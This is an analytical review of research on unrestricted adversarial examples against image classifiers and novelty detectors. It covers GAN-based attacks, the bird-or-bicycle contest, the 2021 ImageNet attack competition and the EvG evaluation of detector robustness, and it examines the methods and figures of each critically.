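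Song and colleagues say that their result does not break the defences, since it concerns a different kind of attack. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, still found the comparison "somewhat misleading" and asked for a clearer warning. The result does show that a certificate implies little about digits in general, and the same holds for larger images. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes GAN attacks on an ImageNet classifier certified with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. The classifier's accuracy was 63.1% on ordinary images, 37.8% when the search changed the generator's noise inputs, and 21.7% when it changed the inputs that control style.

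### When the generator makes the mistake

The success rate was above 80% for every digit except 1. Only 48.3% of the supposed 1s that fooled the Raghunathan classifier, and 57.3% of those that fooled the Kolter–Wong classifier, looked like 1s to the workers. If the generator is given the label 1 but produces a 7, a classifier that outputs "7" is right, but the search records an error because the output differs from the label. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, which may make it unusually easy to turn into something else.

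Even a good generator can cause many of these false reports, because the search keeps only the disagreements. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images of the digit 1 and gets ten of them wrong, and the classifier classifies those ten correctly but misclassifies ten of the other 990. Both systems are about 99% accurate, but half of the twenty "errors" the search returns are the generator's mistakes.

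This effect can be large with other generators. Dunn and colleagues generated digits with an ordinary GAN, without any search, and collected those that the Kolter–Wong classifier labelled differently from the digit the GAN was asked to produce. People agreed with the instruction in 66% of cases. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined two tools that search inside generative models, each starting from images of the digit 5. People recognised almost all of the resulting MNIST images as digits, but only 58% of the recognisable ones from one tool and 54% from the other were still 5s. For house numbers, the figures were 9% and 46%.

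More varied pictures can make the problem worse. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues had avoided this dataset because crowd workers find it harder to label. In one setting the classifier mislabelled 69 generated images, all of which would have counted as errors without human labels. Two assessors agreed that 22 of them showed something from one of the ten classes, and that only five still showed the intended class. The search had no penalty for moving away from the starting code and took larger steps when it got stuck, which may explain why some images lost their intended class.

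### Real or synthetic?

An attacker could also fool a certified classifier by making larger pixel changes, so Song and colleagues compared this approach with their GAN search. They raised the PGD limit to 0.31 for the Raghunathan classifier and 0.2 for the Kolter–Wong classifier, which gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%, close to those of the GAN search. Workers then saw an adversarial image next to a real digit and had to pick out the synthetic one, which they would do correctly 50% of the time by guessing.

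For the Raghunathan classifier, workers spotted 92.9% of the PGD images and 76.8% of the GAN images. For the Kolter–Wong classifier, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. The GAN images were harder to spot, but most still did not pass for real digits.

The test also provides little evidence about whether people could read the digits. Another NeurIPS reviewer thought the PGD images looked like ordinary digits with a fuzzy background, which is easy to notice because MNIST backgrounds are plain black. The difference might be smaller for photographs with busier backgrounds.

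### The linear argument

Song and colleagues explain why such images exist by extending a common account of norm-bounded attacks. If a two-class classifier's score s(x) is nearly linear in the n pixel values, with weights of about size one, changing each value by ε can change the score by about ε·n. If the score is also nearly linear in the m numbers of the latent code, s(g(z, y)) ≈ w_g·z + b_g, with weights of similar size, changing each of those numbers by ε can change the score by about ε·m. With 100 latent numbers and ε at 0.1, the score changes by about 10, which may be enough to reverse the classifier's decision.

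This argument assumes an ideal generator that produces an image of class y for every code, so any change of label must be the classifier's error. With a real generator, small changes to the code can add up to an image that no longer shows class y, and the results for the digit 1 suggest that they often did.

The paper's appendix tries to relax the assumption. It considers random linear functions with independent weights of limited size and derives an upper limit on how much a small change in the inputs can alter the average output. The limit is lower for functions with fewer inputs. A generator has fewer inputs than a classifier, so it should be more stable. If they disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong.

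Song and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong and that they have no proof for non-linear networks. The assumption of independence is doubtful because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. The average change per pixel is also a poor guide to what an image shows, since adding a short bar at the top turns a 1 into a 7 but leaves most pixels unchanged.

The evidence is better when the generator is close to ideal. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) describes a search on FONTS, a synthetic dataset for which researchers know exactly how codes produce images. The search still found misclassified images, which were clearly transformed versions of the originals. Errors of this kind therefore occur even without a faulty generator, although a faulty generator inflates the count.

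If a generator could draw every legitimate image, checking all of its codes would reveal every unrestricted adversarial example, but real GANs cover much less. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) traces a lack of variety in AC-GAN images to the second classifier, which pushes classes apart even where they overlap in reality. Such a GAN may never draw a 1 with serifs because it looks a little like a 2. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists similar limits for a later GAN attack, including the small number of latent dimensions and the need for a generator specific to one subject, such as faces. A search may therefore find nothing because its generator cannot draw the images the classifier gets wrong.

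### Could a novelty detector catch these images?

Song and colleagues end by suggesting two defences: training methods that cope with different kinds of input, and methods that reliably detect covariate shift. Novelty detectors are meant to detect shifted inputs, but Song and colleagues did not test one.

Riccio and Tonella tested two novelty detectors, DAIV and SelfOracle, which score images by how poorly a model reconstructs them. SelfOracle accepted all the MNIST digits from the two generative tools, and DAIV accepted 97% from one and 90% from the other. More than half of the accepted images were readable digits that the classifier got wrong. The detectors were right to accept these, since a readable digit is an inlier. A generator learns to imitate its training data, so it is not surprising that a detector trained on the same data accepts its images.

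The detectors also had a few real misses in the same study. One of the tools produced 20 images that an ImageNet classifier got wrong, and both detectors accepted all of them. The two human assessors agreed on only ten of the images, and judged that four of those showed no real-world object. SelfOracle's threshold was very permissive, since it targeted one false alarm in 10,000, but DAIV accepted the same four images.

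Training the classifier on the generated images works better, at least against a fixed generator. Dunn and colleagues found that a digit classifier quickly learned to resist Song and colleagues' attack. They then adjusted the generator's weights to fool each new version of the classifier, and this attack still succeeded after 30 rounds of training.

The original definition leaves out outliers because the oracle has no label for them. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, added two labels, one for natural images outside the listed classes and one for noise. They then searched a GAN trained on logos for designs that traffic-sign detectors would report as signs. These detectors find and label signs in street scenes. They have no separate novelty score, but they should report nothing for a logo, so a logo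 labelled as a sign is an outlier wrongly accepted.

The search kept the average and spread of the latent numbers close to those the GAN had seen in training, since the logos otherwise looked artificial. It succeeded in 67% and 76% of attempts against two detectors and 5% against a third. Kotuliak and colleagues printed nine of the logos on ordinary paper and photographed them from six positions, and the detectors often reported a sign with over 90% confidence. They never reported a sign for two ordinary logos. The researchers judged by eye that the adversarial logos looked like ordinary ones and did not ask crowd workers, so it is unclear whether other people would have mistaken any of them for traffic signs.

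## The bird-or-bicycle contest and its rule against confident mistakes

The classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked had to label every image, however strange. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (September 2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest in which a model could decline to answer. For each picture, the model returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers search for a clear picture of a bird that the model calls a bicycle, or the reverse. The model counts as broken if they find even one, no matter how many other pictures it gets right.

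### What abstaining changes

Because the model can abstain, it only has to detect the pictures it is likely to get wrong, which will often be unlike its training data. If it had to answer every time, it would need to label every possible picture of a bird or a bicycle correctly. Defenders may use any mechanism to decide when to abstain, such as putting a novelty detector in front of an ordinary classifier and abstaining on whatever the detector flags.

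The model may abstain on up to 20% of clean pictures, whereas FPR@95 allows only 5%, so the detector can be stricter. In the earlier example with five traffic signs and five cats, accepting four signs instead of all five would cut the number of accepted cats from three to one.

The contest tests only part of a novelty detector's job. A model that calls a cat a bird isn't penalized, because the judges discard the cat. Every picture that counts shows a bird or a bicycle, so its class is familiar, though its setting may not be. The contest therefore tests for confident mistakes on these two classes, but not for failures to flag objects from other classes. It also has no penalty for abstaining on an odd but recognizable bird, though many users would want an answer.

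Laidlaw (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, makes the usual argument for this leniency, that abstaining is often less harmful than a wrong answer where safety matters. The paper's simplest method takes an adversarially trained classifier and abstains on any input within a set distance of the boundary between two classes. That helps with pictures the classifier only just gets wrong, but an attacker who can choose any picture can look for one well beyond the boundary. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, show that in a two-class problem a designer can gain robustness only by giving up some ordinary performance, whichever inputs the model abstains on.

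### The rules

Brown and colleagues chose the task of telling birds from bicycles because people can do it reliably for any picture, machine learning already does it perfectly on ordinary test images, and a hand-written program could not do it. The last condition mattered because the contest was about the security of machine learning.

Attackers get the defender's code and trained weights, so they can follow gradients. They may submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) mentions new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models. An appendix to the proposal estimates how little of the space of possible images norm-bounded attacks cover. If each pixel may move by 16 units, it can take about 32 of its 256 values, or one eighth. For an image of 229 by 229 pixels, the fraction covered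 is one eighth to the power of 52,441, so even the neighbourhoods of 40,152 test images together cover almost none of the space. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all possible images are random noise, which the judges would throw out.

A new picture has no existing label, so at least three people judge each one. They say whether it contains a bird or any depiction of a bird, then answer the same question about bicycles. The picture is valid only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also fill at least half the picture, with no part cut off or hidden, and it must be a real bird or bicycle, not a toy or a drawing (photorealistic renderings are allowed). These conditions exclude many pictures that people would find easy, such as a sparrow half behind a branch. Brown and Olsson say they wanted to make the task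 as easy as possible for defenders.

The rules require 80% accuracy on a private set of clean pictures, which stops a model from abstaining on everything. A defender might try to build a model that recognises pictures of that kind and abstains on all others. The organisers reserved the right to run extra tests for overfitting to the private set, but they said that abstaining on every adversarial picture was acceptable. A winning model might therefore have abstained on most photographs from other sources.

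A defence could compete for the main prize once it had a "stake", a small reward for whoever broke it. A review board would stake promising defences, and teams could also pay to stake their own. Each week the organisers would publish the new attack pictures and send them to the judges. Defenders could appeal against a verdict. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool, after the board had checked every picture the judges had rejected.

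### Three submitted pictures

Suppose a model abstains unless it gives one label a probability of at least 0.90. It abstains on 150 of 1,000 clean pictures and labels the other 850 correctly, so it qualifies. An attacker then submits three pictures.

| Picture | Judges' answers | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live robin, close up | All three: definitely a bird, definitely no bicycle | Bicycle, 0.97 | Defence broken |
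| A bicycle with a frame shaped like a heron | All three: definitely a bicycle; one is unsure whether the frame depicts a bird | Bird, 0.95 | Picture discarded |
| A badly blurred bird | Two: definitely a bird; one: probably a bird | Bicycle, 0.93 | Picture discarded |

If the model had called the robin a bicycle with a probability of only 0.85, it would have abstained and the defence would not have been broken. If all three judges had been sure that the heron bicycle depicted no bird, the image would have counted and the model's answer would have broken the defence.

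A majority vote, which Song and colleagues used, would have labeled the blurred picture a bird and counted the model's answer as a mistake. Under the unanimity rule, one doubtful judge is enough to keep the answer from counting as a mistake. The attacker can submit a slightly sharper version the next day, but the model can abstain on it without penalty, because the 20% limit on abstentions applies only to the clean set.

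### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted evidence that someone could at least beat a fixed set of attacks. They prepared 1,000 rotated and shifted pictures and 1,000 pictures with small pixel changes found by SPSA, a method that estimates gradients from a model's outputs. Another 100 came from the boundary attack, which needs only the model's final answers and moves along the border where those answers change. The scoreboard also included common image corruptions.

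Passing such a test proves little. Brown and colleagues showed this with a deliberately "uninteresting" defence that adds random noise to the picture and reports every probability as exactly 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the border that the boundary attack follows, and the rounding removes the slopes that SPSA estimates. The defence stopped both attacks completely without improving the underlying classifier.

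The project's code repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the best entries. The scores are accuracies at 80% coverage, which exclude the 20% of pictures on which a model is least confident.

| Model | Clean | Corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain's ImageNet-trained baseline, September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
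| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li), January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato), December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) shows boundary-attack pictures made against a bird-or-bicycle model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The attack had added obvious bird features to pictures of bicycles to move the model towards the wrong answer. Human judges might well have rejected such pictures as ambiguous, so an attacker has to work harder to make a valid one against this kind of model.

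After the last entry, the organisers wrote that its submitters had "claimed to solve" the warm-up, and that they themselves were verifying the claim and preparing to launch the full contest. The full contest most likely never ran. There is no public record of a launch, a staked defence or a prize. The contest's repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, later passed to Open Philanthropy, and a listing dates its last code change to 17 September 2020.

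The winning warm-up entry probably would not have lasted 90 days. Its name suggests that it used local linearity regularisation, which trains a network so that its loss changes almost linearly near the training images. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019), the source of the method, reports 47% accuracy on ImageNet under a strong white-box attack that changed pixel values by at most 4/255. A bird-or-bicycle model would probably do much better, because ImageNet has a thousand classes and the test did not allow abstention. But it would have to make no mistakes against attackers who could study its weights and choose their own pictures.

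### The 2021 ImageNet competition

A later contest with unrestricted attacks did run, but it was for attackers only. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes how contestants altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers that could not abstain. For each of the thousand classes, the organisers picked 15 photographs that the target models had classified correctly, then divided the photographs equally among three stages.

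A computer scored the first two stages by multiplying the share of images that fooled the models by two measures of quality. One, based on the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of all the altered images with those of the originals. The other, LPIPS, uses a network's features to estimate how different each altered image looks from its original. The organisers included LPIPS partly to stop contestants from submitting unrelated pictures found online, which the bird-or-bicycle rules would have allowed.

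In the final stage, five annotators compared each successful image with its original. If a majority decided it no longer showed the same thing, it scored zero. Otherwise the annotators rated its quality on five levels, and its score was the average rating divided by five. (The paper lists the best level as 1, but the formula only makes sense if the best is 5.) The blurred bird would probably have passed the vote but received a low quality rating.

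The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000, with an average quality of 2.85. This implies that it fooled the target on about 78% of the photographs and that its successful images were, on average, slightly worse than the middle level, "so so". The next level down describes images that people cannot recognise at a glance, so a panel that had to be unanimous would probably have rejected many of the winning entries.

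The methods were also more restricted than the contest's name implies. Three of the top five teams, including the winner, report in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that they limited their pixel changes to a fixed maximum. The fourth-placed team had tried many methods and chose this one because it got a better machine score. The winners had no access to the target models, so they attacked one group of networks and used a second group as a check. They raised the limit in steps from 4 to 64 units and stopped when the second group's confidence in the correct label fell below 1%. This suited the contest, which rewarded staying close to the original.

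It probably left larger weaknesses unexplored. In a later paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), the winning team tested its method on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, whose accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 78.7%. An attack that altered colours and textures instead, with no fixed limit per pixel, reduced accuracy to 47.8%.

### One mistake or a score?

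The bird-or-bicycle rule counts a model as broken whether it fails on half of all attack pictures or on one picture found after two months of searching. A graded score would distinguish the two. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018), a contest held the same year, used the median size of the pixel changes that an attack needed. Graded scores can also reveal a lack of progress. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, one of the bird-or-bicycle organisers, shows that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off for about four years, a pattern that a list of broken defences would not have shown.

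Brown and colleagues defend their rule by pointing to the harm a confident error can do, for instance when a self-driving car's model reports with high confidence that nobody is in front of the car when someone is. Good average performance is little reassurance against such an error. Carlini argues in the talk that chance will not produce a failure that a determined attacker cannot, so a model that made no confident mistakes under attack would also be safe from accidental ones.

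Another argument for the rule, which the proposal does not make, is that a percentage needs a population of pictures, and there is no obvious one when attackers may submit anything. Song and colleagues' success rates show how easily such a figure can mislead, because they are shares of pictures that the classifier had already got wrong. Limiting the attacker to small changes solves this problem but brings back the restriction that the contest was meant to remove.

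The one-mistake rule is the right test of a claim that a model never makes confident mistakes, since a single valid picture disproves it. Surviving for 90 days is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that few people tried to break the model. The rule is also a poor way to compare models while all of them fail, as they did in 2018. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe even small pixel changes as a largely unsolved problem. The organisers considered smaller prizes for defences that survived for less than 90 days, which would have provided a rough grade. Publishing how long each defence lasted, and how many valid pictures attackers had tried on it, would have shown partial progress while still counting any confident mistake as a failure.

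## Searching for outliers that novelty detectors accept

The bird-or-bicycle contest could not show whether a detector would wrongly accept an outlier such as a cat. Yoon and colleagues look for this error with Evaluation-via-Generation (EvG), which generates outliers and searches for the one that the novelty detector gives the lowest novelty score. The search is black-box, so it submits images and reads their scores but never uses gradients.

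### Three ways to vary an outlier

EvG searches for the code z, a short list of numbers, that minimizes f(g(z)). The function g turns the code into an image, and f gives that image's novelty score. Yoon and colleagues call the set of all images that g can produce a variation model, and they tried three of them.

- **Affine.** Five numbers move an existing outlier around: rotation (up to 45 degrees either way), horizontal and vertical shift (up to 10 pixels), size (0.9 to 1.5 times the original) and slant (up to 30 degrees).
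- **Colour.** Four numbers change an existing outlier's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- **GAN.** A StyleGAN2 generator, trained on the outlier collection, turns 64 numbers into a new image. The code must lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. There is no starting image, so the search can combine features that no single photograph in the collection has.

The first two can change an image's content, although Yoon and colleagues describe them as leaving it unchanged. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so a shift of 10 pixels both sideways and upwards pushes more than half of the picture out of the frame. That could change the right answer for a classifier, but it matters less here because part of a house number is still an outlier.

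### A search that sometimes accepts a worse image

The novelty score has many separate low points across the codes, and a search that only ever moves downhill stops at the nearest one. Yoon and colleagues therefore draw codes at random from the distribution

p(z) = exp(−f(g(z)) / T) / C,

where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to one. Codes whose images look familiar to the detector are more probable. The temperature T controls how strongly: near zero, almost all the probability sits on the lowest score, while a high temperature makes all codes about equally likely. Detectors use very different scales, so Yoon and colleagues first rescale each one's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on inliers. They then set T to 1 for every detector.

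The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm draws from such a distribution without computing C.

1. Start from a random code and compute the score of its image.
2. Propose a new code by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. Generate the new image and compute its score.
4. If the score is lower, move to the new code. If it is higher by an amount d, move with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise stay.
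5. Return to step 2. After 2,000 steps, keep the image with the lowest score seen at any point.

Suppose the current image scores 1.2 and the proposed one scores 1.7. At T = 1, the algorithm accepts the move with probability exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. At T = 0.1, the probability is exp(−5), or less than 1%. The algorithm always accepts a move from 1.2 down to 0.9. Accepting some moves to higher scores lets the search leave one local minimum and find a lower one elsewhere.

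(The paper's appendix prints the acceptance rule with the opposite sign and keeps the last image instead of the lowest-scoring one. With that sign the search would drift towards images the detector flags, so it is presumably a slip.)

A long enough run would visit every low point, but 2,000 steps may be too few, and at T = 1 the search readily accepts moves that raise the score. If all of a generator's images scored between 1 and 2 on some detector, the algorithm would accept even the worst move 37% of the time and would hardly differ from choosing codes at random. The search is therefore probably weaker against detectors whose scores vary little between outliers, which may make those detectors look more robust than they are.

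### Fourteen detectors, two kinds of attack

The inliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the outliers were house numbers from SVHN and celebrity faces from CelebA. Three of the fourteen detectors were already known to fail on house numbers, with an AUROC below 0.1, and served as a check on the method. The search against these three returned blurry pictures of nearly one colour, which earlier studies had identified as their weakness. The other eleven had an AUROC above 0.93 on house numbers, and five reached at least 0.994.

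For each detector and variation model, Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 separate searches, or chains, of 2,000 steps, which meant scoring ten million images. The fastest detectors could do this in about half an hour on one graphics processor, but the slowest, CSI, would need about three days, not counting image generation. They computed the AUROC by comparing the 5,000 images that the chains returned with 10,000 ordinary inliers.

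Yoon and colleagues also ran a norm-bounded attack on the same detectors, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on the 0–1 scale. The table gives AUROCs for four detectors with house numbers as the outliers.

| Detector | Basis of the novelty score | No attack | Small pixel changes | GAN search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAE | Error in rebuilding the image | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.005 |
| ATOM | Classifier trained on hard, perturbed outliers | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.616 |
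| SNGP | Classifier designed to be less certain far from its training data | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.488 |
| CSI | Several scores from features learned without labels | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.893 |

Small pixel changes hardly affect NAE but ruin SNGP, while the GAN search does more damage to NAE. ATOM easily beats CSI under pixel changes but loses to it under the GAN search. Across the eleven strong detectors, the rankings under the two attacks have a correlation of −0.09, so resistance to one attack on house numbers did not predict resistance to the other.

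On faces, by contrast, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.75, and ATOM does best under both attacks. Its AUROC under the GAN search is 0.771, while CSI's falls to 0.484. The reversals on house numbers show that a detector can resist one attack and fail under the other, but not that the two kinds of robustness are generally unrelated.

The AUROC without any attack is a better guide to how the detectors rank under the GAN search. The correlation between the two rankings of the eleven detectors is 0.81 for house numbers and 0.88 for faces. In both collections, the detector that did best on unaltered images also did best under the GAN search. Eleven detectors are a small sample, and some of the differences are only a few thousandths. Still, the search changed the detectors' scores much more than their order.

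### How strong was the pixel attack?

The pixel attack was weak because it had to estimate slopes from the scores alone, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with access to the gradient would do more damage. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that follows the gradient to make the features of perturbed outliers statistically similar to those of inliers, in every layer of the network at once. On the same datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and with the same limit of 0.01, it raised the FPR@95 of ReAct, a strong detector that EvG did not cover, from 19% to 95%, which is what guessing would give.

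NAE's 0.900 may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a robust detector. ATOM's 0.992 is easier to believe, since its training included gradient-based perturbations. The GAN search didn't use gradients either, so both attack columns probably understate what a better-informed attacker could do.

The simpler variation models were also effective. Rotating, shifting, resizing and slanting house numbers reduced the AUROC of CEDA, a classifier trained to be unsure about outliers, from 0.987 to 0.636. The same changes reduced the AUROC of Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein's certified detector from 0.943 to 0.565, but its guarantee does not cover them. CSI kept an AUROC of 0.940, probably because it was trained with similar transformations.

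### The most familiar outlier

To measure the worst case, Yoon and colleagues also report MinRank, the number of inlier test images, out of 10,000, that score lower for novelty than the lowest-scoring outlier. A perfect detector has a MinRank of 10,000. A MinRank of 0 means that some outlier scores lower than every inlier.

| Detector | MinRank, ordinary house numbers | MinRank, GAN search |
|---|---|---|
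| NAE | 11 | 0 |
| ATOM | 6,203 | 1,522 |
| SNGP | 2,427 | 0 |
| CEDA | 3,348 | 0 |
| CSI | 8,208 | 6,866 |

The measure corresponds to a rate of false alarms. A threshold strict enough for CSI to catch every ordinary house number would also flag about 18% of inliers. Catching every image from the search as well would raise that to 31%. For ATOM, the figures are 38% and 85%. SNGP would have to flag essentially all inliers to catch everything the search found.

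When the outliers were faces, CEDA's AUROC under the GAN search was 0.636, better than the certified detector's 0.570, but CEDA's MinRank was 0, compared with 1,720 for the certified detector.

MinRank can also be used to compare the search with the test set attack, which uses only ordinary photographs. For CSI, an AUROC of 0.893 means that the average chain ended on an image that looked more novel than 89% of inliers, while the most familiar-looking house number in the test set looked more novel than only 82%. Picking the best photograph from the test set therefore worked better than an average chain. The same was true for ten of the eleven strong detectors on house numbers, with ATOM almost a tie, and for all eleven on faces.

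The search did better when Yoon and colleagues ran many chains. The best image from 1,000 chains had a lower score than the best ordinary photograph in every case except SNGP on faces, where MinRank was 13 with the search and 8 without it. But running 1,000 chains means scoring two million images, while the test sets contain at most about 26,000. Some of the improvement may come from trying more images rather than from the search method. Scoring two million random images from the same GAN would separate the two effects, but Yoon and colleagues don't report doing this.

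### What each detector misses

The images that the chains returned show different weaknesses in different detectors.

- The Mahalanobis-distance detector confidently accepts pink and cyan images. Colour changes alone reduced its AUROC from 0.993 to 0.484 on house numbers and from 0.796 to 0.064 on faces. Its designers' method tunes it on examples of the outliers, so it had already seen 1,000 house numbers.
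- SSD, which measures distance in features learned without labels, consistently accepts photographs of blonde white women.
- ACET, a classifier trained on perturbed outliers, tends to accept generated faces with a particular expression.

A fixed test set could have contained all of these images, but its average score would not have revealed a pattern in colour or hairstyle. Once a developer knows of such a pattern, they can collect more pink images and test whether the colour causes the problem. Yoon and colleagues identified the patterns by eye and did not run such tests, so the true cause could be something that accompanies the blonde hair, such as a bright background.

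Yoon and colleagues also tested whether images that fool one detector fool others. Detectors with similar designs tend to share weaknesses. CEDA, ACET, the certified detector and outlier exposure all rely on a classifier's confidence, and images that fool one of them often fool the others. SSD and CSI, which both learn features without labels, also share some weaknesses. NAE and the Mahalanobis detector were fooled by images found in searches against many other detectors.

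Outlier exposure and CSI, by contrast, each caught the worst outliers found for the other. Flagging any input that either one flags would therefore stop an attacker who had searched against only one. It might not stop an attacker who searched against both, for example by minimising the higher of the two rescaled scores. Yoon and colleagues did not test combinations.

### Are the generated images really outliers?

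EvG counts every generated image as an outlier. Yoon and colleagues define an outlier as an image that has no chance of coming from the inlier distribution. They prefer this to a definition based on low probability density because density depends on the scale used for pixel values. Squaring every value, for instance, would change which images have low density without changing any picture, but images with zero density would still have zero density.

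However, nobody can calculate whether a picture has exactly zero density. In practice, the definition relies on the judgement that house numbers and faces do not belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and on the assumption that a GAN trained only on house numbers will produce only house numbers.

This is safer than using a generator trained on all ten digits, as Song and colleagues did, because a generator that has only seen house numbers could draw a recognisable frog or aeroplane only by accident. But the search favours images that the detector scores as familiar, and MinRank depends on a single image out of two million, so even a very rare accident could affect it.

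During the search, according to the appendix, the GAN sometimes produced images that looked like noise, which it did not do when Yoon and colleagues sampled from it in the ordinary way. They found no way to prevent this and kept the images, since noise is clearly not a CIFAR-10 photograph. Accepting noise is an error, but it is not evidence about how a detector handles natural variation among house numbers, which EvG was designed to test. Yoon and colleagues do not report how many of the images were noise, so it is unclear how much of NAE's fall to 0.005, for example, comes from believable house numbers.

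Riccio and Tonella suggest that keeping a generator's internal values within the range seen in training is a partial remedy. Of the two generator-based tools they studied, one did this. The other did not, and they think this is probably why it produced more images that people could not recognise or that had changed class. EvG already confined its codes to a sphere, but that was not enough.

Yoon and colleagues report no human labelling. It would have taken little work for MinRank, at least, because five runs on eleven strong detectors and two outlier collections give only 110 images. By comparison, Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people to judge the images in their benchmark, with two people for each image and a control question to catch careless answers.

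### Following the gradient through a GAN

Hu and Pang's attack in *Fooling machine learning models* (2025) is the closest successor to EvG. They trained StyleGAN on photographs of faces and on cartoon faces, then searched its codes for images that get past a novelty detector. An image also had to receive a label chosen in advance, such as "aeroplane", so every successful image is an outlier that the detector missed and that was confidently misclassified.

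Hu and Pang followed the gradient through the detector and the generator for up to 5,000 steps when they had access to the weights. Without access, they used up to 25,000 queries of Powell's method, which searches along one direction at a time and needs only the model's outputs. They attacked ODIN, outlier exposure and ATOM, each with a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers. The table shows results for one network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of faces as the source of the attack images.

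| Detector | Ordinary outliers accepted | Attack success with gradients | Attack success without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 55% | 96% | 45% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.11% | 44% | 35% |
| ATOM | 0.014% | 86% | 23% |

The first column counts every accepted outlier, while the others count only those that also received the chosen label, so the attack without gradients can score lower against ODIN than ordinary outliers do. Attacks got past the other two detectors far more often than ordinary outliers did. ATOM accepted about one ordinary outlier in 7,000, yet most searches with gradients got past it. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the size of each step, raised the success rate against ATOM to 99%.

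The attack also worked with images of churches, a type of outlier that the detectors' inventors had used in their own tests. When it used gradients, it succeeded 50% of the time against ATOM and 27% against outlier exposure.

Some of the figures for attacks with gradients are clearly too low. Against outlier exposure, the search succeeded for only 13% of cartoon faces with gradients, but 63% without them. An attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them, so knowing them cannot make the attack harder. The gradient search must have been getting stuck, as Sehwag and colleagues suspected of their own attack on a different detector.

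Without gradients, the attack's success depended heavily on the task. When the inliers were traffic signs, its success rate against ATOM was below 3% for every network and image source, compared with 55% to 63% with gradients. Keeping the weights secret would have stopped most of these attacks, at least within 25,000 queries.

Hu and Pang also compared their GAN search with norm-bounded attacks, but only on classifiers without a novelty detector. With gradients, nearly all the methods succeeded almost every time. Without gradients, and starting from faces, the GAN search succeeded 92% of the time on traffic signs, compared with 25% for the best norm-bounded attack. On CIFAR-10, the best norm-bounded attack did slightly better than the GAN search, at 98% to 90%.

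Yoon and colleagues based their attack on ZOO, one of these pixel attacks. ZOO was by far the weakest of the four gradient-free attacks that Hu and Pang tried. Starting from photographs of faces, it succeeded in 24% of attempts on CIFAR-10, while the other three succeeded in 77% to 98%. This is further evidence that EvG's comparison overstated how well detectors withstand small pixel changes.

Each of Hu and Pang's success rates for CIFAR-10 comes from only 100 images, ten per class, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. They also did not ask people to look at the images, and nothing in their search keeps the code close to those used to train the GAN. Some of the successful "faces" may therefore no longer look like faces, the same problem Yoon and colleagues found with house numbers.

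### Where later work went

There appear to be few other direct successors. Most tests of detector robustness have continued to use small pixel changes. For instance, the 2024 paper *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* studies attacks such as PGD on detectors that work with an already trained classifier. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argue that earlier defences looked effective because their inventors had tested them with very small changes or weak attacks, but they respond with a stronger PGD attack rather than a different kind of image.

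Researchers have more often used generators to make outliers for training. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) describes 100,000 outliers made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) create outliers by pushing the features of inliers across the boundary between two classes. *GOOD* (2025) uses an ordinary classifier to steer the generator away from the inliers.

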